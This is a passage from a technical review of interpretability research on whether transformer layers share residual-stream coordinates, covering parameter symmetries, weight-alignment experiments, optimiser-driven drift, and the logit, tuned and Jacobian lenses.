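| Ran them in random order | Better than reverse order |
| Gave them all the same input and averaged the results | Better than skipping, worse than reverse order |
| Replaced them all with copies of the centre layer | Worst by far |

The reversed and shuffled layers still improved the output, even though their inputs came from depths they were never trained on. This is hard to explain unless the middle layers use roughly the same coordinates, and it also shows that these layers do contribute something. Cosine similarities between the states also suggest shared coordinates. In Llama 2 13B, the states of the middle layers resembled one another, while those of the first few layers and the last one or two differed. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude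 that the model may have three representation spaces, for its beginning, middle and end.

They take the failure of the copied layer as proof that the middle layers perform different functions. This is the weaker part of their evidence, because a layer that runs 20 times in a row may keep adding a similar update until the state is unlike anything the later layers received in training. That would ruin the output even if the other middle layers did much the same thing.

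The order of the layers did matter for some tasks. Nearly every change reduced performance most on maths word problems and abstract reasoning, and much less on commonsense questions. Running the layers in parallel worked acceptably on every benchmark except the maths problems. A shared set of coordinates lets layers exchange places, but a step that uses another step's result must still come after it.

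Short benchmarks can also make layers look more dispensable than they are. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that models with deleted layers benefit less from reasoning for longer. A small error on one token has little effect on a multiple-choice answer, but it has many more chances to affect the result of a long chain of reasoning.

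## Is a skip connection enough to keep layers in the same coordinates?

A skip connection does not by itself keep layers in the same coordinates, even though it carries each state forward in its old ones. Jeong and colleagues trained residual networks with and without an activation function, the non-linear step in each layer. Without one, neighbouring layers first aligned but then moved out of alignment as training continued, whereas with ReLU they stayed aligned.

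### Different weights, same function

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways different weights can compute the same function. When two consecutive linear layers have no skip connection, the first can rotate its output and the second can undo the rotation. Any invertible matrix (one that another matrix can undo) can take the place of the rotation, and each gap between layers can have a different one. All of these weights give the same loss, so training has "flat" directions in which the weights can move without making the network better or worse.

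A skip connection blocks this simple move, because it also brings in the old state in its old coordinates. But a linear residual network has another way to do the same thing. Write $T_l = I + W_l$, so that $x_{l+1} = T_l x_l$. The network is now a plain product of matrices again, and we can replace each one by

$$T_l \;\to\; M_l\, T_l\, M_{l-1}^{-1}$$

Suppose each layer of a linear residual network multiplies the state by $I + W_l$, and an invertible matrix $M_l$ changes the coordinates of the layer's output. The new weights are $M_l(I + W_l)M_{l-1}^{-1} - I$. The skip path still adds the old state, but the $-I$ term subtracts it, and the other term writes the updated state in the new coordinates. Each $M_l$ cancels against the $M_l^{-1}$ in the next layer, so the network's output doesn't change if the first and last $M$ are the identity.

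For example, take two residual layers that each double the first entry of the state:

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

They turn (1, 1) into (2, 1) and then (4, 1). Now put a 90° rotation, which sends $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, between the layers. The new weights are

$$W_1' = \begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2' = \begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first layer adds (−2, 1), which gives (−1, 2), the old middle state turned by 90°. The second layer adds (5, −1), and the result is (4, 1) as before.

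A linear network with 16 layers and $d = 256$ has 16 × 65,536 weights, but its output depends only on the product of the layer matrices, which has 65,536 entries. At least fifteen sixteenths of the degrees of freedom in the weights therefore make no difference to the output, with or without skip connections.

### What the activation function rules out

Suppose each layer computes $x + \sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is an activation function. To rotate the states by $R$, we would replace $W$ by $RWR^\top$, and the layer would then need $\sigma(Rz) = R\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. This property is called rotation equivariance, and ReLU doesn't have it. If you rotate (1, 1) by 90° and then apply ReLU, you get (0, 1), but if you apply ReLU first and then rotate, you get (−1, 1).

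Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices can pass through each activation function in this way. Every invertible matrix can if there is no activation function, but with ReLU, only matrices that reorder the entries and multiply them by positive numbers can. They checked this on a five-layer image classifier without skip connections, by transforming one layer's output, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

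Even without skip connections, ReLU removes most of the freedom to choose coordinates, including rotations. Each layer can still reorder and rescale its entries independently, so entry 5 of one state need not correspond to entry 5 of the next. Godfrey and colleagues note that layers joined by skip connections must all use the same reordering and rescaling.

In a transformer, the MLP's activation function acts on the neurons, not directly on the entries of the stream, so applying the same rotation to the stream at every depth leaves the model's output unchanged if the weights are rotated to match. However, a pre-norm model can't apply a different rotation at each depth. To rotate the state by $R$, a layer would have to add $(R - I)x$ to it, which doubles when $x$ doubles. Normalisation makes the layer's update the same for $x$ and $2x$.

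*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same point about the architecture: a separate rotation per block needs extra matrices on the skip path. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) does so for rescaling, which needs an extra factor there. The following changes leave a pre-norm transformer's output the same:

| Change to the weights | Which coordinates change |
|---|---|
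| One rotation of the whole stream (with RMSNorm) | The stream's, in the same way at every layer |
| An invertible matrix on a head's queries, compensated in its keys | Only those inside the head |
| An invertible matrix on a head's values, undone by its output matrix | Only those inside the head |
| Reordering an MLP's neurons | Only those inside the MLP |

(Rotary position encoding restricts the second row.) None of them gives neighbouring layers different coordinates for the stream. But this rules out only exact changes of coordinates. If the states at some depth all had about the same length, a layer could approximately rotate them.

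### Sixteen layers on handwritten digits

Jeong and colleagues tested the argument on 16-layer networks with $d = 256$, trained to classify MNIST digits. Each layer computes $x + \sigma(Wx)$ with a single square matrix $W$. They trained each version for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) with the Adam algorithm, from three random starting points.

One way to test whether neighbouring layers read the same part of the state is to compare their leading input directions. The singular value decomposition gives each matrix's leading input direction, which is the one the matrix stretches most. The score is the absolute cosine between these directions in neighbouring layers, averaged over the network. Random directions would score about 0.05.

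The score depends on the coordinates, as it must for this purpose. In the two-layer example above, both original matrices have the leading input direction (1, 0), so the score is 1. After the rewriting, the directions are (0.96, −0.29) and (−0.29, 0.96), and the score is 0.55, although the network computes the same function.

| Skip connections | Activation function | Alignment of weights | Alignment of summed gradients | Test accuracy |
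|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ReLU | 0.959 | 0.961 | 97.6% |
| Yes | None | 0.257 | 0.851 | 90.9% |
| Yes | Rotation-equivariant | 0.435 | 0.480 | 95.7% |
| No | ReLU | 0.360 | 0.106 | 72.7% |
| No | None | 0.041 | 0.050 | 70.6% |

The gradient columns help explain why the weights align. A gradient lists how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights against it. With skip connections, the error signal that reaches layer $l$ is the signal from layer $l+1$ multiplied by the identity plus a correction, so neighbouring layers get similar signals. In the ReLU network, the gradients had an alignment of 0.95 at the first training step, when the weights had only 0.04. The weights became more aligned as the updates accumulated.

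The second row shows that this isn't enough. The gradients of the linear residual network stayed aligned when summed over training, but the weights ended up with little alignment.

An earlier version of the paper tried to test whether the missing ingredient is any non-linear function or specifically one that doesn't commute with rotation. It used $z \cdot \tanh(\lVert z\rVert)$, which is rotation-equivariant and looks non-linear, and alignment was as low as in the linear network. But $\lVert z\rVert$ was between about 5 and 41 in these networks, where tanh is almost exactly 1, so the function returned its input almost unchanged. Jeong and colleagues withdrew that test and instead used the function in the third row, $z / \lVert z\rVert$, which keeps the direction of its input and sets its length to 1.

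The new function reached less than half of ReLU's alignment because its gradients were already poorly aligned, at 0.480. The weights kept almost all of the gradients' alignment, so drift was not the cause. The linear network, by contrast, lost its alignment on the way from the gradients to the weights.

Breaking the rotational symmetry doesn't help if the layer stays linear. Replacing the activation function with a fixed reordering or a fixed rescaling of the entries gave an alignment of only 0.138 and 0.163, respectively, because the layers still multiply together as matrices and the rewriting with $T_l$ still works.

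The symmetry can also be broken to different degrees. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The same matrices pass through it exactly for every slope between 0 and 1, but alignment fell from 0.911 at a slope of 0.1 to 0.194 at 0.7. To capture this, Jeong and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the rotation comes before or after the activation function:

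$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \sigma(Rz) - R\,\sigma(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \sigma(z)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random rotations $R$ and over the vectors $z$ that occur in the trained network. The rank correlation between this number and alignment was 0.89 across 12 non-linear residual networks without normalisation.

A network doesn't need aligned weights to classify well. A tanh network reached 97.0% accuracy with an alignment of 0.846, while a leaky ReLU network with a slope of 0.7 reached 96.5% with an alignment of 0.194. Alignment seems to matter for exchanging layers. When Jeong and colleagues replaced each pair of neighbouring matrices with their average, without retraining, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points with ReLU, 19 with tanh and 30 with this leaky ReLU. These results come from one starting point per network.

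### Alignment that forms and then drifts away

Jeong and colleagues started the weights of the linear residual network near zero so that the first updates would outweigh the random starting values. After one epoch of training, the alignment was 0.99. Gradients can therefore align the weights without any activation function.

By epoch 15, alignment had fallen to about 0.19. The layers' leading directions had turned 83° to 90° from where they were after the first epoch, and they had not turned together. In the ReLU network, they turned only 15° to 31° and did so together, which kept alignment at about 0.95.

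The weights lost their alignment between epochs 5 and 13, and the gradients lost theirs abruptly at epoch 15. This order suggests that drifting weights changed the states until neighbouring layers no longer got similar error signals. Accuracy fell from 92% to 61% at epoch 15 and then recovered to 92%, but alignment didn't recover.

Adam can move a network's weights in directions that make no difference to the loss. The gradient has no component along these flat directions, so plain gradient descent with tiny steps doesn't move the weights along them, but Adam rescales the step separately for each weight, which can tilt it into flat directions. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. If you rotate a network's weights, train it and rotate them back, gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, while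 Adam gives a different one.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, make this contrast more formal. They look for quantities that stay constant during training when the steps are infinitely small. If a network multiplies its input by $v$ and then by $u$, gradient descent keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant. In numerical calculations for a simplified form of Adam, they found no such quantity in two-layer linear networks, except when every layer has a single neuron.

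They also prove that a skip connection doesn't change the constant quantities inside a block, but that in ReLU ResNets no constant quantity involves only the last matrix of one block and the first matrix of the next. Jeong and colleagues cite this theorem to support their account of drift. The theorem is consistent with the failure of the simple move between blocks, but it concerns ReLU networks, where Jeong and colleagues saw no collapse, so it doesn't explain the drift in linear networks.

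Adam is the likely source of the drift, but the experiments don't establish this. Jeong and colleagues repeated the main comparison with gradient descent and momentum, and the linear residual network again had low alignment. But in those runs the updates never outweighed the starting weights in the leading direction, so they couldn't show whether the weights drift.

### Blocking the drift

The collapse might only coincide with the movement along flat directions. Jeong and colleagues therefore removed that movement and watched what happened. For a very small change of coordinates, $M_l = I + A_l$, the rewriting changes the weights by

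$$A_l T_l - T_l A_{l-1}$$

At every training step, they calculated the part of Adam's update that has this form and subtracted it. Its length was 38% of the full update's in the first epoch and as much as 86% later.

In the unmodified network, alignment fell from 0.96 to 0.16 by epoch 14, and accuracy briefly crashed to 9%. The crash was deeper than in the first run because this was a separate implementation. With the flat part removed, alignment stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the same period, and accuracy stayed between 85% and 90%. With only 70% of the flat part removed, the collapse came at epoch 26 instead of 14. With all of it removed until epoch 25 and none removed afterward, alignment collapsed by epoch 43.

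This is good evidence that the drift causes the collapse in this network. But drift doesn't fully explain it, since alignment still decayed slowly to 0.53 by epoch 50 with the flat part removed, and they didn't find out why. All the drift experiments used a single starting point and a linear network that started near zero.

They also tested the opposite change by inserting rotations into trained networks. In the linear residual network, they could compensate for the rotations exactly, so accuracy stayed at 91.5% while alignment fell from 0.167 to 0.049. No such compensation exists in the ReLU network. Rotations of up to 1 radian (57°) at each layer reduced its accuracy from 97.6% to 50.2%, and rotations of up to 2 radians reduced it to 10.3%, roughly chance.

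### From the toy network to Llama

Jeong and colleagues trained a small Llama-style transformer, with 8 layers, $d = 256$ and 34 million weights, on Wikipedia text. Its perplexity was 41.9 with skip connections and 1700 without. The model without skip connections had learned very little, so we can't use its near-random alignment scores to predict how a working transformer without them would behave.

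Removing the MLP's activation function did not break the model, because attention, normalisation and the multiplication in the gated MLP are still non-linear. Perplexity rose only from 41.9 to 43.2, but the alignment of the gate matrix, whose output normally goes through that activation function, fell from 0.662 to 0.366.

The same pattern is clearer in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and $d = 4096$. The matrices align on the side that faces the residual stream, which is the input side for matrices that read from the stream and the output side for matrices that write to it. Random directions would score 0.0125 in Llama.

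| Matrix | Side facing the stream | Small transformer | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Input | 0.405 | 0.82 |
| Key | Input | 0.627 | 0.77 |
| Value | Input | 0.209 | 0.13 |
| MLP gate | Input | 0.662 | 0.80 |
| MLP, second input matrix | Input | 0.225 | 0.61 |
| Attention output | Output | 0.129 | 0.89 |
| MLP output | Output | 0.554 | 0.70 |

On the side that faces away from the stream, most of these matrices show no alignment from layer to layer, although the gate's alignment is a moderate 0.57. We should expect this general lack of alignment if layers share the stream but each has its own internal coordinates.

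The value matrix is the exception, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to the lack of a non-linear function acting on the values. When they added one to the small transformer, the value matrix's input-side alignment rose from 0.20 to 0.33 and its output-side alignment from 0.04 to 0.47, while perplexity hardly changed (42.25 and 42.36, averaged over three starting points). They repeated no other transformer experiment from several starting points. They couldn't run the corresponding test on queries and keys, because removing the softmax would change attention itself.

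They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemma-3-12B, the matrices that write to the stream had little alignment on their output side. This may be because Gemma 3 normalises each output before adding it to the stream, so these matrices alone don't determine what enters it. Jeong and colleagues suggest this explanation for OLMo 2, whose attention output matrices are also poorly aligned.

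In a ResNet-50, the convolutions that read from the stream had an alignment of 0.59 between neighbouring blocks of the same resolution, while those that write to it had only the alignment expected by chance. It is not known whether batch normalisation causes this.

### Aligned weights and shared coordinates

The alignment between two layers' weights is indirect evidence about whether they use the same coordinates. Low alignment doesn't establish that the coordinates differ, because the layers may read different directions even if every direction means the same thing in both. For example, one layer might detect names and the other verbs.

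High alignment is also limited evidence of shared coordinates, because the score compares only one direction per matrix. In the ReLU network, the second strongest input directions of neighbouring layers had an alignment of only about 0.2. A score that counts all 256 directions, weighted by strength, was 0.249. The 0.959 therefore shows only that neighbouring layers have nearly the same strongest input direction.

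The result also depends on which directions you compare. Jeong and colleagues computed a second score that compares each layer's main output direction with the next layer's main input direction. It was 0.564 for the ReLU network with skip connections and 0.590 for the one without. Without skip connections, each layer has to use the previous layer's output, so adjacent layers align even if no direction keeps its meaning over several layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found a small amount of alignment between consecutive matrices in larger networks early in training, which became more diffuse later.

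In a 2023 study of individual entries in the stream, Elhage and colleagues trained a transformer with a different fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The stream was still an ordinary running sum, so its states kept the same coordinates from layer to layer, but the layers' weights read and wrote in different coordinates each time. The model's loss was essentially the same as a normal transformer's.

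Each layer's stored matrices therefore had to work in coordinates unrelated to those of any other layer, and the model learned the translation into the shared stream during training. Comparing the stored weights without first combining each matrix with its rotation could easily miss that the layers share a stream. Measuring how much the coordinates change with depth requires looking at the states.

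## How far do representations drift in models that have skip connections?

The obvious way to read a transformer's intermediate state is to apply the model's own unembedding to it and see which words come out. This works on some models and gives nonsense on others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues attribute part of the failure to "representational drift", meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. All the models they examined have skip connections.

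### The logit lens

Suppose we stop the model at layer $l$. The final state is the current one plus whatever the remaining layers would add:

$$x_L = x_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(x_k)$$

The model's logits are $W_U\,\mathrm{N}(x_L)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding and N the final normalisation. The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_l(x_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{N}(x_l)$$

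A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed this in 2020 and found that GPT-2's decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer.

In the earlier example with two neurons, the states were (1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 3), and the token's row in the unembedding was (0.5, 1, 1). The lens gives logits of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. These are the running totals of what the embedding, layer 0 and layer 1 contributed directly, so the logit lens is direct logit attribution stopped partway. (In a real model the normalisation divides by a different number at each layer.)

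The lens makes most sense if every layer improves a draft of the prediction, and there is some evidence for this. Belrose and colleagues compared each update in Pythia 6.9B with the gradient of the loss at that layer, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. But the cosines were never larger than 0.05 in size, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient. This is well above chance for vectors with 8 million entries (one text's states, joined end to end), but most of what a layer writes doesn't immediately improve the prediction.

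The logit lens barely works on several models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI, and tried running the model's last layer before decoding. Even with that change, the decoded tokens for GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top token was often the one the model had just received. This output reflects that token's embedding, which the running sum begins with, rather than a prediction of the next token.

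The lens can still be biased where it gives plausible tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predicted probabilities over many positions in a text and compared the result with the same average for the model's real output. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two separately trained models of very different sizes. They argue that we therefore can't interpret the lens's predictions as a belief that the model updates layer by layer, because a rational belief shouldn't keep moving in a predictable direction.

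### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues kept the unembedding and put a learned step in front of it, one for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{N}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

They call the pair $(A_l, b_l)$ a translator. The constant vector $b_l$ approximates the average of the later layers' updates, which the logit lens drops. If those layers add nearly the same vector to every state, the unembedding depends on that vector, and a lens without it is wrong about the same tokens every time. The $d \times d$ matrix $A_l$ is meant to correct for drift by mapping layer $l$'s coordinates to those of the final layer.

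Training adjusts only the translator and leaves the model alone. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(p_L \,\Vert\, p_l)\,\big]$$

where $p_L$ is the model's final probability distribution over next tokens and $p_l$ is the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction, not the word that actually came next. If a model wrongly predicts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the translator's target is "Sydney" too. A translator that trained on correct answers could pick up knowledge that the model itself doesn't use.

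The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and lower perplexity in all the model families tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Translators also carried over from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations from Anthropic's Helpful Harmless dataset, translators fitted to LLaMA did about as well for Vicuna as ones fitted to Vicuna itself, and on ordinary text they were at most 0.3 bits per byte worse. So fine-tuning seems to leave the coordinates mostly unchanged.

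### Drift in Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues measured drift directly by comparing the covariance matrices of the states at different layers. A covariance matrix is a $d \times d$ table of how much each pair of entries in the state varies together across tokens. They treated each table as one long vector and took the cosine between pairs of these vectors, which removes the effect of the states' overall size.

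Unlike CKA, this score changes when the coordinates rotate. Take a layer whose two entries have variances 4 and 1 and no covariance. After a 90° rotation, the variances are 1 and 4, and the similarity falls from 1 to 8/17, or 0.47. The score is also incomplete because it depends only on which directions vary most. Two layers could have the same covariance but use the same directions for different things.

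From layer 4 onward in Pythia 12B, two of the 5,120 entries have far larger variance than the rest, and at first they dominated the comparison between layers. If two entries have 20 times the standard deviation of the others, and all are uncorrelated, those two make up about 98% of the covariance matrix's squared Frobenius norm. With the two high-variance entries removed, the similarity between layers fell smoothly as the distance between them grew. The covariance at the last layer often differed sharply from that of the layers before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, because the unembedding works in the last layer's coordinates.

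To measure the practical effect of this drift, Belrose and colleagues also applied the translator for one layer to the states of another and recorded how much the prediction loss rose. The increase was usually small for nearby layers. Across pairs of layers, its rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78, so the loss tended to rise more when the two layers were less alike. Part of that correlation is expected because both quantities change with the distance between layers. The loss also rose more when they applied a translator from a layer with the two outlier entries to a layer without them than when they did the reverse. A plausible reason is that the translator for the layer with outliers relies on them.

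### Why an affine map nearly repairs the mismatch

A matrix followed by a constant is called an affine map. To see why one goes so far, suppose each remaining layer were exactly affine, with $F_k(x) = B_k x + c_k$. Then

$$x_L = (I + B_{L-1})\cdots(I + B_l)\,x_l + \text{constant}$$

The whole stack is equivalent to one matrix and one constant, so a translator could reproduce it perfectly. In an earlier example, sixteen residual layers each rotated the state by 5.7°, until a probe fixed in the starting direction read about 0. One matrix that applies all sixteen rotations corrects this drift completely.

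Real layers aren't affine, but Oskin estimates that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of its input. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) uses the near-linearity of single steps differently, fitting a separate linear operator to the layer-to-layer changes for each topic. A translator can't supply the information that later attention layers will bring in from other tokens, because its only input is the state at one position.

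The success of the tuned lens shows that intermediate states already contain much of what determines the prediction, and that a simple map can extract it. It doesn't show that only the coordinates change between layers, because the map can also do some of the later layers' computation. For example, it could send the direction for "the country is France" straight to the direction for the word "Paris". The lens would then decode "Paris" even if the model only makes that step five layers later.

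Belrose and colleagues checked that the tuned lens relies on directions that matter to the model. They found the directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M with the most influence on the lens, removed each from the model's state, and measured the effect on the model's output. The directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the output had a rank correlation of 0.89. This rules out a lens that depends on irrelevant features, but the lens could still reach a prediction at an earlier layer than the model does.

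The repair can also fail. *LatentLens* (2026) tried to decode image tokens in models that process images and text together. It reports that the tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one combination of language model and image encoder and was worse on three. For one of those three, its output was more interpretable in early layers but much less so in late ones. The training target may explain this, since the likely next word after an image patch often has little to do with what is in the patch.

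### Outlier entries and the privileged basis

Large transformers often have a few entries in the residual stream with values up to 20 times those of any other, like the two dominant entries in Pythia 12B. This is odd if the stream has no privileged basis, because features with random directions would spread over all the entries and no single entry would stand out.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested whether the axes in which a model stores its state are special. If a state were a sum of random directions, its entries would look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur. In a model with 200 million weights and $d = 1280$, the kurtosis of the states was far above 3, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 entries that reached outlier values. After a random rotation of the same states, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the extreme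 values are tied to the particular axes the model uses.

To find where the outliers come from, they then trained models with rotations built in. In one model, a single random rotation separated the stream's coordinates from those in which all the layers do their calculations, and the outliers appeared only in the layers' coordinates. In another, described in the last section, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. They conclude that the layers produce the outliers together, and that this is possible only if the layers' stored weights use the same axes.

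Outliers arise partly because layers share coordinates, and they make drift harder to measure. Two layers can look similar only because both have the same large entries, or different only because one lacks them.

Individual entries also change gradually with depth. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the last token's state before every attention and MLP step in Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For most entries, the correlation between values at consecutive steps was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. Attention changed the states less than the MLPs did.

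They describe this continuity as unexpected, given that the stream has no privileged basis. But the skip connection makes continuity likely along any direction, not only the 4,096 axes. The next value along a direction is the old value plus a change, so the two are correlated unless the change is large. A correlation of 0.8 still allows an unrelated change whose standard deviation is three quarters of the entry's. If every step had a correlation of 0.95 and the changes were unrelated to one another, the correlation would be 0.6 across ten steps and only 0.04 across all 63.

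Mutual information between an entry's values at successive steps, which also captures non-linear dependence, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that later layers favour simpler, linear relations.

### Turning or fading

As the stream grows, old content can become hard to read even if its direction doesn't change. In GPT-2 XL, the length of the state grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, so the state becomes nearly five times as long. If layer 5 writes a vector and no later layer changes it, the vector has about a fifth of its original weight after normalisation when layer 41 reads it. One proposed reason for the growth is that in a pre-norm model it's easier to outweigh old content with larger new vectors than to erase it.

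This matters for interpreting the largest drift reported here, which comes from *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026). Henry tracked the directions of 17 concepts, such as credibility and formality, through 29 language models. At each layer, a concept's direction was the difference between the average state for sentences that express it and the average for matched sentences that don't. Henry divided each model's layers into regions, each around a layer where the two groups of sentences were especially well separated, and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each region.

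The average cosine was 0.285, while sampling noise alone would have given about 0.970. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. If the skip connections kept concepts in fixed directions, the cosines should be close to 1.

However, the cosine would also drop if later layers added something new and left the old direction alone. Suppose the early difference between the two groups has length 1 and stays in the stream, and later layers add a perpendicular difference 3.4 times as long. The cosine between the early and late directions is then about 0.28, but a layer that reads along the old direction still receives the old signal, though normalisation makes it weaker. Henry's measure can't distinguish this from a true rotation, in which the old signal would be gone. Removing the later direction reduced the separation between the two groups by 66% on average,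 compared with 0.07% for random directions, but this doesn't show what happened to the earlier direction.

The study is a single-author preprint, and its second version withdrew several claims made in the first. A probe taken just after the direction stops rotating beat one taken mid-rotation in 69% of cases. In the control, it beat probes from other layers at a similar depth only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. Taking a probe from a later layer therefore helps, but the exact point where rotation stops seems to have no special value.

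### Do individual features persist?

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) splits the states into features to see which ones continue from layer to layer. It trains one sparse autoencoder on the states of all layers at once, mostly for Pythia models. If layers share coordinates, a feature should switch on at some layer and stay on, because the skip connection carries it forward.

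Over 10 million tokens, individual features were active at several layers, but for any one token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, which varied from token to token. The variation across layers was about a hundred times greater for the pooled tokens than for a single token. In larger models, features were active at more layers, and the states in neighbouring layers were more similar.

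Lawson and colleagues suspected drift, so they translated the states with pretrained tuned lenses before giving them to the autoencoder. This changed the results little. If features were switching off only because the coordinates had moved, the translation should have kept more of them active. But the tuned lens aligns only what affects the next-token prediction, so it may leave the rest of the state misaligned.

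The autoencoder may also hide persistent features, because it represents each state with only the 32 strongest. A feature whose vector stays in the stream unchanged can drop out of this list when later layers write stronger ones. The measurement therefore doesn't distinguish a feature that has been removed from one that is still present but no longer among the strongest 32.

Other studies train a separate autoencoder for each layer, then match features between layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches them by comparing the autoencoders' weights, without running any text through the model. The matches were best at a moderate level of sparsity and became unreliable when more than about 100 features were active at once. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that most features in the residual stream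 change relatively little across layers. It adds that features often concern the form of words, such as their first letters, in early layers and more abstract content in late ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Lawson and colleagues. Pairing features by their weights shows that a direction mostly keeps its meaning between neighbouring layers, but a feature followed on a single token is often no longer among the model's strongest signals a few layers later.

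### The Jacobian lens

The most discussed successor to the tuned lens replaces the trained matrix with a calculated one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a small change to a state at layer $l$ and token $t$ alters the final state at that token and all later ones, and average over tokens and a thousand texts:

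$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens then decodes $W_U\,\mathrm{N}(J_l x_l)$. Setting $J_l$ to the identity gives the logit lens. This approximation is nearly right in the last layers, where few updates remain, and gets worse in earlier layers.

The two-neuron example shows how the Jacobian lens differs from an affine map. Between $x_1$ and $x_2$, layer 1 cancels a change in the second entry and passes it on to the third entry three times as large. The Jacobian therefore turns $x_1 = (1, 2, 0)$ into (1, 0, 6), which gives a logit of 6.5. The logit lens gave 2.5, and the true value is 4.5. The Jacobian lens omits the constant (0, 1, −3), which comes from the neuron's threshold and which a tuned lens can learn.

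Leaving out the constant makes the Jacobian lens a poor predictor of the model's output. Through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its predictions were further from the model's final prediction than even the logit lens's, and the tuned lens's were closest. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they want to find intermediate steps in the model's calculation. On one prompt, the model had to identify a planet and then name its colour. The Jacobian lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens decoded "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens decoded "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments before 58%.

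On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. On prompts that require several reasoning steps, removing the Jacobian lens's directions from the model's states changed the output about twice as much as removing those of either other lens. This supports the suspicion that a trained affine map, like the tuned lens's, performs some of the later layers' computation instead of only translating the model's states.

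They also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and that without the constant $b_l$ its output was almost the same as the logit lens's. So its better predictions there came from $b_l$, which is the same for every input. The near-identity matrix doesn't prove that early layers already use the final layer's coordinates. In the original tuned lens, training starts the matrix at the identity and penalises departures from it, so the matrix may stay there when changing it would improve predictions only slightly.

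A constant that improves predictions for every input at once probably encodes which tokens are common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied the tuned lens to early layers and found that the ten most frequent tokens dominated the predictions, which it interprets as models guessing common words until they have enough information. But if early translators in other models behave as they did in Sonnet 4.5, some of those guesses come from the lens rather than the model.

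The tuned lens doesn't always decode the model's final answer from earlier layers, however. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applied it to Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models reading sequences from an artificial random process with known next-token probabilities. The predictions decoded from early and middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. The translators were trained only on the model's output, so the better prediction must already have been in the states.

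The Jacobian lens can also miss directions that matter. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. If the later layers turn a direction by 90° in one text and by −90° in another, the average is zero, so the lens misses the direction although it matters in both texts. They prove that the lens favours directions whose effect is large and consistent across tokens and texts, regardless of how much of the state's variance lies along them. Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions their lens identifies account for at most 10% of the variance, so the lens reveals almost nothing about whether the rest drifts.

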